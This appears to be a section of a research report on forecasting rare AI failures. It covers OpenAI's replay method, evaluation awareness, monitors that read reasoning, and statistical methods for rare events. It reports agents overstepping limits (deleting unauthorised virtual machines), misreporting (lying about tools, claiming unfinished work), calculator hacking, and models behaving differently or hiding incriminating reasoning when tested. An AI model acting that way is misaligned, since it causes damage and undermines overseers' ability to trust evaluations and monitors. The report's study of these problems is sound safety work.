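Models can also often tell that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts against the intentions of its users or developers. The awareness can grow during training. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research reports in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that signs of it rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one model. When Apollo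 later tested GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this was part of the reason Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

The effect has no fixed direction, so researchers can't correct for it by a standard amount. A model that identifies a conversation as a likely test may behave more carefully because it is being watched, or less carefully because nothing real is at stake.

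### The five steps of a replay

Deployment simulation, as OpenAI calls its method, does without invented test prompts.

1. **Sample.** The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes everything after it.
2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
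4. **Estimate and freeze.** The developer adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the instructions for a grader for each kind, and counts. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. **Check after release.** The same graders label real conversations with the new model. The developer then looks at whether the list was complete, whether each rate moved in the direction forecast, and how close the forecast came.

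The clinics could replay last month's messages with a new model. They would need each medical record as it stood when the patient wrote, since a record that included the later diagnosis would make the task too easy.

A replay tests only one reply from the new model, and everything before that reply comes from a conversation with the old model. If the new model asks more questions, patients will write different second messages, which the old conversations won't contain. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement. The check in step 5 can also miss errors in the forecast. If the grader overlooks the same failures before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and observed failure rates are both too low.

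Williams and colleagues tested the method on the changes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Of the 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the others. Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed or harmful content, such as hate and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine cover other behaviours, such as claiming to have finished work that the model has not done. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but they already had the outcomes for the two earlier changes.

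### Direction of change, and the 92% figure

To say how far a forecast is from the real rate, Williams and colleagues use the symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller:

$$\max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2},\ \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2. By this measure the median error was 1.5, although OpenAI says the worst errors were roughly ten times as large. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the rates run from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, so a forecaster who knew only that invented facts are common and extremist content is rare would also get a high correlation.

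Predicting which failures will become more common is a harder test of the forecast. The researchers could compare the replay with OpenAI's hard prompts for nine categories of disallowed content. The first and third rows below are their totals, and the others come from recounting the individual cases they list.

| Cases | Replay right | Hard prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| All comparable cases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
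| The same, without extremism | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 only, all nine categories | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Extremism affects the result so much because no model failed any of the hard prompts in that category. The prompts therefore showed no change in any of the three comparisons, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a wrong answer. That is defensible because the real rate changed each time, by factors between 2.5 and 18. But most of the replay's overall lead then comes from one category in which the prompts were too easy to cause any failures. The two methods disagreed in eight of the 27 cases, and the replay was right in six of those. If each method were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, the replay would do at least this well about one time in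 seven.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists as a key point that the simulation "correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time". This figure is the 12 out of 13 in the table. It excludes categories without hard prompts and, as the article later explains, all cases in which the rate changed little, which nobody can identify before release. With the categories without hard prompts included, the replay got 84% of the large changes right, and over all comparable cases it got 74% right. Because it is based on only 13 cases, the 92% figure is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%.

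The 92% figure also measures only whether forecasts got the direction of change right. A forecast that a failure will rise from 10 to 11 per 100,000 counts as correct if the rate goes to 100. In their forum post, Williams and colleagues attribute the 92% to their GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4.

### The previous model's rate as a rival forecast

A developer can forecast failure rates without new testing by assuming that each failure will stay as common as it was with the last model. Replay is worth running only if it predicts better than that assumption. For GPT-5.4 it did not, because its average score was slightly worse, although it scored better in 11 of the 20 categories.

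The score in this test was not the multiplicative error, because ratios behave badly when counts are small. If a failure occurs once in 200,000 replies, a sample of that size will contain none of them 37% of the time, and the ratio of any forecast to zero is infinite. For their descriptive figures, Williams and colleagues get round this by adding half a failure to each count and one to the number of replies. For the formal tests they chose the negative log-likelihood. If $K$ of $N$ replies contain the failure and the forecast was $p$, the score is

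$$-\bigl(K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\bigr)$$

which is lower the less surprising the count would be if the forecast were true. The score takes account of the sample size, and on average no forecast does better than the true rate.

Its drawback is that common failures dominate the score. The forecast for fabricated facts was 127 per 100,000 and the real rate was 322, 2.5 times as high. The forecast for calculator hacking, the misuse of the browser tool that first appeared in GPT-5.1, was 1.7 and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. But relative to a perfect forecast, the first error worsens the score by about 40% more than the second. Williams and colleagues say they care most about large multiplicative errors, so the registered test does not quite measure what they want to know.

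Three categories largely decided whether the replay or GPT-5.2's old rate better predicted GPT-5.4's failures. The replay was much more accurate on lying about tools, where GPT-5.2's rate was 65 per 100,000, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 198 and the actual rate was 207. Fabricated facts roughly cancelled that advantage, because the old rate of 268 was much closer to the outcome than the forecast was. The replay did worse overall because of calculator hacking, without which the two methods would have been almost equally accurate.

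The researchers tested the difference by reversing the signs of the categories' results in every possible combination. In 66% of the combinations, the average favoured replay at least as strongly as the observed average did (p = 0.66), so the test gives no evidence that replay is better.

Williams and colleagues explain the result by noting that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and that their replay has a fixed bias. When a rate doesn't change, the old rate is a nearly perfect forecast, so any bias makes the replay less accurate than the old rate. The replay had the smaller multiplicative error in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that did not. That suggests using the replay to warn of large changes and relying on the old rate otherwise, but calculator hacking shows the danger of doing so. The replay predicted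 that the rate would fall 85% from GPT-5.2's 11 per 100,000, but it tripled. For the clinics, with 200,000 replies a month, the forecast would mean about three cases a month and the outcome about 70.

A developer can remove much of a fixed bias by also replaying the old model and using only the ratio between the two replays. For harassment, the replays gave 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4, which is much closer to the actual rate of 63.4 than the plain forecast of 36.5. The gain is smaller over all nine categories of disallowed content for which the paper lists both replays. The typical error (the geometric mean) is about 1.4 with this adjustment, 1.5 for the plain replay and 1.6 for the previous model's rate.

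### What happened to the preregistration

Williams and colleagues preregistered their forecasts and tests, filing them publicly in advance so that they could not adjust them to fit the outcome. They changed the analysis twice after preregistering it. The p-values below give the probability that chance alone would produce an advantage at least as large as the one observed.

| Version | Against the previous model's rate | Against hard prompts |
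|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The April version changed the forecasts after the team made the replay more realistic, but it kept the same categories and tests. The team first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, and then found two mistakes that had favoured their method. They had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous model's rate look like a poor predictor. They had also miscalculated the estimates from hard prompts, and correcting these made the rival method stronger.

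The researchers deserve credit for publishing all three versions, but the history weakens the positive result. The only forecasts completed before release beat neither rival at the usual 5% level. The p = 0.006 result depended on a mistake, and Williams and colleagues say that the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation. The hard-prompt rival was also weak. The researchers converted its scores into rates by fitting a line for each category to just three earlier models, and for non-violent wrongdoing this gave 0.7 per 100,000 when the real rate was 11.4. In its public summary, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered without mentioning the amendment. It compares replay with the previous model's rate only for categories that changed a lot, where replay did better.

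### Imperfect replay and changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of real use, or because users' conversations have changed since the sample was taken. Williams and colleagues measured these two errors separately after GPT-5.4 was released. They replayed the model on its own conversations, so any difference from the real failure rate came from the replay. They compared this result with the original forecast, in which GPT-5.4 had continued conversations from GPT-5.2, to measure the effect of the change in conversations.

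Imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate the replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this. If they are right, the method should now work considerably better than its published results suggest. But errors from imperfect replay can also cancel errors from changes in users' conversations. Suppose the replay shows only half the failures it should, and users' conversations then change so that the real rate halves too. The forecast would be right by luck, and fixing the replay alone would raise it to twice the real rate.

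The effect of changed conversations may not be as small elsewhere. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, if the clinics began to accept photographs of rashes, last month's messages would contain none, so replaying them would not test how the model handles photographs.

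Even without such a change, the date of the sample matters. In the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions probably explain some of that variation. The researchers sampled from long periods to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

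### Whether models recognise a replay

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to compare real conversations, replayed ones and six groups of ordinary evaluations. They had separate copies of the model classify each transcript as real use or a test, and had monitors search the original model's reasoning for signs of awareness of being tested.

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Ordinary evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
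| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The model seems to have recognized most of the ordinary tests from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from users trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

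Recognising a test is less likely to change a model's behaviour when the model has little reason to act differently. GPT-5.2 classified almost every transcript from AIME, a mathematics competition, as a test, but reasoned about grading or oversight in only 1.5% of them. In tests designed to elicit cheating, it reasoned about grading or oversight in 76%. Replaying real conversations therefore has the greatest advantage for misaligned behaviour, where recognising a test is most likely to distort the results.

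The replay's rates are lower than those in real use on all three measures. A reply under Williams and colleagues' forum post suggests that models start to wonder whether they are being tested when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens less often in a replay without realistic tools. If this is right, the replay arouses less suspicion because it leaves out part of real use.

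### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a chat mostly requires the text of the conversation. Replaying a coding agent's task is harder because the agent may call hundreds of tools that read or change files and online services, which have changed since the original task. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses. They tested it on a sample of about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. A judge, also a language model, saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it wrongly chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator

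- the record of the original task,
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands,
- a database of past tool responses, and
- read-only access to online services.

The judge then chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

That result depends on the judge. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated ending won only 42% to 43% of the time, though the models under test had changed too. More direct evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, where the rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI.

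The method also detected a real deterioration. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions in replayed coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, and that monitoring of real use inside the company showed increases of similar size. In one real case, a user had authorised deleting three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. The agreement between replayed tasks and real use is encouraging, but the replay was not purely a forecast, because some of the tasks came from a nearly final version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

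OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found 34 severe flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but test awareness might explain some of it. Astra's reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks, which several models had carried out. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags, though this check misses any suspicions the models didn't write down.

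The monitor that raises the flags also relies on the models' written reasoning. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models, so some of the apparent improvement could come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour.

### Forecasts for later ChatGPT models

OpenAI has continued to publish replay results for ChatGPT. In the GPT-5.5 card, it called the method experimental and said that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. By July 2026 it was forecasting changes for GPT-5.6 Sol by comparing replays of the new and old models. It predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. OpenAI treated a change as real if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It did not correct for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories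 would pass the test by chance.

The card also gives median errors of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These compare a replay of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations with what GPT-5.5 did in the originals. They measure how faithful the replay is but leave out the effect of changed conversations, so they are not the error of the forecasts.

OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the replay of GPT-5.6 Sol. The replay of GPT-5.4 had produced only about a twentieth of the real rate, so the new result is reassuring only if later improvements have fixed that underestimate.

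GPT-5.4 is the only model for which these papers and cards compare blinded forecasts with real rates in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcomes because it had changed the replay software in the meantime, and that it will prioritize such checks in future. The safety and alignment sections of the Astra card do not compare the ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.6 with outcomes either. Improving the software is sensible, but a developer that does so before every release needs to keep the old version running long enough to score the old forecasts.

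### Public conversations for outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI, who cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the publication of their chats. Williams and colleagues had three newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error of the resulting forecasts was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

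In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories, and found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000, but not reliably from one that happens once in 5,000. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to the work of agents, such as lying about tools. This is unsurprising, because two thirds of the conversations contain at most two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting.

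Replaying WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, even though the conversations predate the behaviour. Old messages can evidently bring out a new failure if the model and its tools are realistic enough. Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, because the final reply may not show what the model doubted.

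Public data also allows comparison between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. Eleven models appeared in both, and the rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the WildChat results may reflect a general tendency that also appears in dangerous situations, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults. They acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge barely changed the ranking, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

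The clinics have better material than WildChat because they hold their own patients' messages and the drafts their current system wrote in reply. Before trusting a forecast for a new model, they could replay the current one on those messages and compare the number of dangerous drafts with the number it produced in actual use. If the replay yielded half as many, they would know that it had failed to reproduce some part of the working conditions, and they could look for the missing part before the new model reached any patient.

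## Failures too rare to appear in testing

If the clinics replay 3,000 real messages through a new model and find no dangerous drafts, they measure a failure rate of zero. But a model that writes a dangerous draft once in 10,000 replies would pass the same test about three times in four, and would still write 20 of them a month.

### The rule of three

If a system fails each test independently with probability $p$, it gets through $n$ tests without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

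$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996, or about 3.

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, or 200 dangerous drafts a month before review. The clinics' current failure rate is also 0.1%, so even a perfect result would only just rule out that the new model is worse. The 95% confidence level means that a model that fails in 0.1% of replies would pass all 3,000 tests only about one time in 20. The probability that this model fails that often also depends on what the clinics knew about it beforehand.

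To bring the bound down to one in a million, the clinics would need three million tests without a failure, which is 15 months of their messages. At one minute per draft, clinicians would spend 50,000 hours checking them. The model would also have to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A model that fails once in three million replies, a third of the target rate, would still fail at least once in the test 63% of the time.

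An upper bound on the failure rate can still be calculated after a failure, but it is higher. The exact method finds the rate at which there would be a 5% probability of seeing no more failures than were observed. In n trials, this gives a bound of about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two. A higher confidence level also raises the bound. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an upper bound of 5.3 per million for models with no failures in a million trials. It uses a 99% interval with 0.5% in each tail, and $-\ln 0.005$ is about 5.3.

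### Tests that fail together

All these bounds assume independent tests, but test items are often variations on one another. Suppose the clinics make their 3,000 tests by rewording 300 messages ten times each. If the model always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the clinics have effectively run 300 tests, and the bound is 1%. If the results agree only partly, a standard approximation divides the number of tests by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of versions per message and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. A correlation of 0.3 reduces 3,000 tests to about 810 and raises the bound to 0.37%.

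A test with no failures gives no information about $\rho$, because it can't show whether failures cluster. The clinics could estimate $\rho$ from an earlier model's failures. Otherwise, the safe choice is to count each original message once.

Kim and colleagues found that models' errors on school mathematics problems were strongly clustered. They turned the problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and ran three models on about 100,000 versions of each template. In one template, 82% of the errors of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Asked for two sevenths of half of 168 balls, it answered 12 instead of 24. The other two models each had a template in which one value accounted for more than 80% of the errors. A test of one of these templates that varied the names but never used the value in question would miss most of the failures,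 however many versions it contained.

### Rare messages and rare replies

A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it, or because the inputs that can cause it seldom do. Suppose two systems draft replies to messages sent to clinics. In the first, one message in 1,000 always gets a dangerous draft. In the second, every message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting one. Both systems have a failure rate of 0.1%, but testing 30 messages 100 times each has a 95% chance of revealing a failure in the second system and only a 3% chance in the first, because the 30 messages probably include none of the bad ones. The remedies also differ, since generating two drafts and comparing them would catch most random failures but not a failure that recurs every time.

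Safety tests usually take one reply per prompt, so they can easily miss failures that appear in a small share of replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

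Another language model judged these replies, and there were so many that even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if the model under test never complied. The Olmo result suggests that the judge wrongly flags replies less often than that. If its false alarm rate is the same for every model, false alarms can account for at most 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

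The probability of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when users ask the same thing in their own words.

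### Extending the tail beyond the sample

A test with no failures still contains information if the analyst can measure how close each message came to causing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a random reply to that query shows the behaviour in question. They convert each probability $p$ into a score:

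$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and has no upper limit, so a forecast score always converts back into a probability below 1. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions $\log S$ is close to a straight line among the highest scores:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

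Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of $n$ future queries, they find the score that one query in $n$ should exceed, by setting $S$ to $1/n$ and solving for $\psi$:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Suppose the clinics test 1,000 messages. One message in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of getting a dangerous draft, and the riskiest has a 1% chance. A line through those two points gives the last two rows of this table.

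| Share of messages at least this risky | Score | Chance of a dangerous draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% (forecast) |

The riskiest of a month's 200,000 messages has a forecast chance of about 16% of producing a dangerous draft. Even the worst message in the test produces one only once in 100 attempts, so the clinics might well have seen none during testing.

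Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about making dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast what would happen with 10,000 to 90,000 others, and with up to 500,000 for one measure. They compared the method, which fits a line to the highest scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts the average errors of both into factors, so 10 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

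| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 50 | 230 |
| Share of queries above a given probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one reply per query | 20 | 330 |

The average error was a factor of 50 because a minority of the forecasts were very bad. For the riskiest query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If the 72% and the average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger tests gave more accurate forecasts. With about 900 queries in the test and 90,000 in use, 86% were within a factor of ten.

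Most of these experiments used the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence, which is quick to compute but ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew 100 to 500 replies per query and checked them for a keyword. The average error for the riskiest query was only a factor of 1.5. Forecasts of how often a model would choose a power-seeking or similar option in multiple-choice questions were also close. The method therefore seems to work best when the probabilities are not tiny.

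Angell and colleagues later extended the approach with better estimates for each query. They used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the risk of the other 70%, and the forecasts agreed well with the observed risk. This was an easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so most requests had versions in both groups.

### Sampling where failures are likelier

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test than in use and then corrects for the difference. The method is old, but Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, brought it to this problem in language models. If $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in real use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, then

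$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each failure counts for less the more the test has over-represented it.

Suppose one message in 1,000 concerns lithium, a drug whose safe dose is close to a toxic one. The clinics' system gives a dangerous reply to 10% of these messages and to 0.001% of all others, so its true failure rate is about 0.011%. An ordinary sample of 2,000 messages would contain about two on lithium, and 80% of such samples would contain no failures. Now suppose the clinics test 1,000 lithium messages and 1,000 others, and find 100 failures, all involving lithium. Lithium messages make up half the test but a thousandth of real use, so each lithium failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002 /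 2,000, or 0.01%, which is close to the true rate.

This estimate is more uncertain than it looks. The other 1,000 messages produced no failures, but by the rule of three, messages like them could still fail at a rate of up to 0.3%, which is 30 times the estimate. A single failure among them would have had a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and would have raised the estimate from 0.01% to 0.11%. Importance sampling gives a precise estimate of the failures that the analyst already knows how to find, but it does not tighten the bound on the rest.

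Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if someone can calculate the weights. A human red team usually can't calculate them, because nobody knows how likely its prompts were to arise in the test or in real use. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by using artificial inputs whose probabilities they set, such as random strings of Spanish words. They estimated how often tiny models would rank a particular next token (a word or part of one) first. They ran over four billion random inputs per setting to find the true rates, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling did best. The methods it beat included one that extrapolates from the model's internal activity without looking for failures.

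When the search finds no failure, importance sampling gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton corrected for this with a formula fitted to the known answers, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a scoring rule that can handle zeros and lets the user decide how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When both errors were penalized equally, the paper's own method mostly scored better than the older extrapolation from internal activity. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could score better because it tends to overestimate. A hospital would probably want that bias, but a team deciding which of 50 possible failures to investigate might not.

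To estimate how often a model gives a rare reply to a given prompt, Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. They adjust the copy's internal activity so that it complies more often, then weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to give about the same estimates. They checked it against 10,000 ordinary replies per prompt, which would contain, on average, only one example of a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000. That sample is too small to confirm much lower estimates, such as the one in a million for Phi-4. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so most buyers could not use it.

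Kim and colleagues' program learns which numbers in a problem tend to cause errors and then tests those more often. Their headline reduction, 156 times fewer runs, comes from one template and one model, with the majority vote of 16 answers counted as a single result. With votes of four answers, the same template and model showed almost no reduction, and no other combination reached a factor of 20. Voting removes random slips and leaves the systematic errors that the program can learn. The program also needs failures to learn from. Where a million trials produced none, Kim and colleagues could only report an exact upper bound on the failure rate of 5.3 per million. That is low enough for "five nines" (99.999% reliability, or at most ten failures per million), but it comes from the number of trials, not from the program.

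### Rare-behaviour estimates for current models

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) measures how often a prompt sets off a runaway reply of at least 20,000 tokens. The method needs only a model's replies, so it could be used on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It estimates one small probability as the product of several larger ones. It starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 10% that produce the longest replies, and generates variations on them whose replies are at least as long. Then it keeps the top 10% of those, and so on. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, 33.5% of the batch reached 20,000 tokens after three rounds, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one prompt in 3,000. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%.

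These estimates are not forecasts of real use, as Eshra and colleagues say. A formula assembled the prompts from the vocabulary of a small language model, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them before Claude could answer. Using a different small model to build the prompts changed some estimates by a factor of about 100. The method can compare models on the same artificial prompts, but the clinics could not use the result in their formula for escaped failures.

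Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built *PosteriorBench*, a benchmark for methods that generate rare replies to a fixed prompt. They drew 50 million replies from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to each of 20 real user prompts, and used a program to search the resulting billion replies for seven easily recognised behaviours, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. They could then check whether a method that produces a behaviour more often produces it in the same forms as the original model. An estimate based on a method that finds only one form of a failure will usually leave out the others.

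No method produced realistic examples with little compute. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little compute, but the examples were unrealistic and results stopped improving after about 100,000 runs. Training the model on genuine examples did better only after about a million runs, most of which were used to find those examples by ordinary sampling. Adjusting the model's internal activity, as Angell and colleagues do, failed altogether for some behaviours, so their efficiency gains may not carry over to other kinds of failure.

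The next table sets out what each of these methods estimates and how well it did.

| Work | What is rare | Models | Rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs | Three tiny transformers | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 | Better than ordinary sampling, but many estimates of zero |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | Tiny transformers | The same | Best method depends on the cost of underestimates |
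| Kim and colleagues | Inputs | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Mostly 0.01% and above | Standard error often about 1% of the estimate |
| Eshra and colleagues | Inputs | Ten open models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.02% to 100% | Agreed with ordinary sampling in all four settings checked |
| Angell and colleagues | Replies | Five small open models | Checked down to about 0.01% | Close to 10,000 ordinary samples |
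| Xun and colleagues | Replies | Mainly Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.001% to 10% | No method both cheap and faithful |

Only the experiments on tiny transformers check estimates of failure rates near one in a million, and in those experiments the failure is outputting a single token. None of this work shows that anyone can measure such a rate in a current model for a failure as complicated as dangerous medical advice.

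### When the tail does not continue

Extrapolation assumes that the riskiest messages in use continue the pattern of the riskiest messages in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested this on prompts marked as toxic in the public WildChat collection. They forecast the highest probability that any prompt would make a model begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast based on 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others. They had extrapolated by a factor of only eight, whereas Jones and colleagues had extrapolated by a factor of up to nearly a thousand.

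Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes. With only ten points, chance tends to make the line's forecast too high. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that their forecasts for the riskiest query were too low only 34% of the time. The true tail may also curve away from the line in either direction. The most dangerous cause is a rare kind of input missing from the test, because it makes the forecast too low and nothing in the test reveals it.

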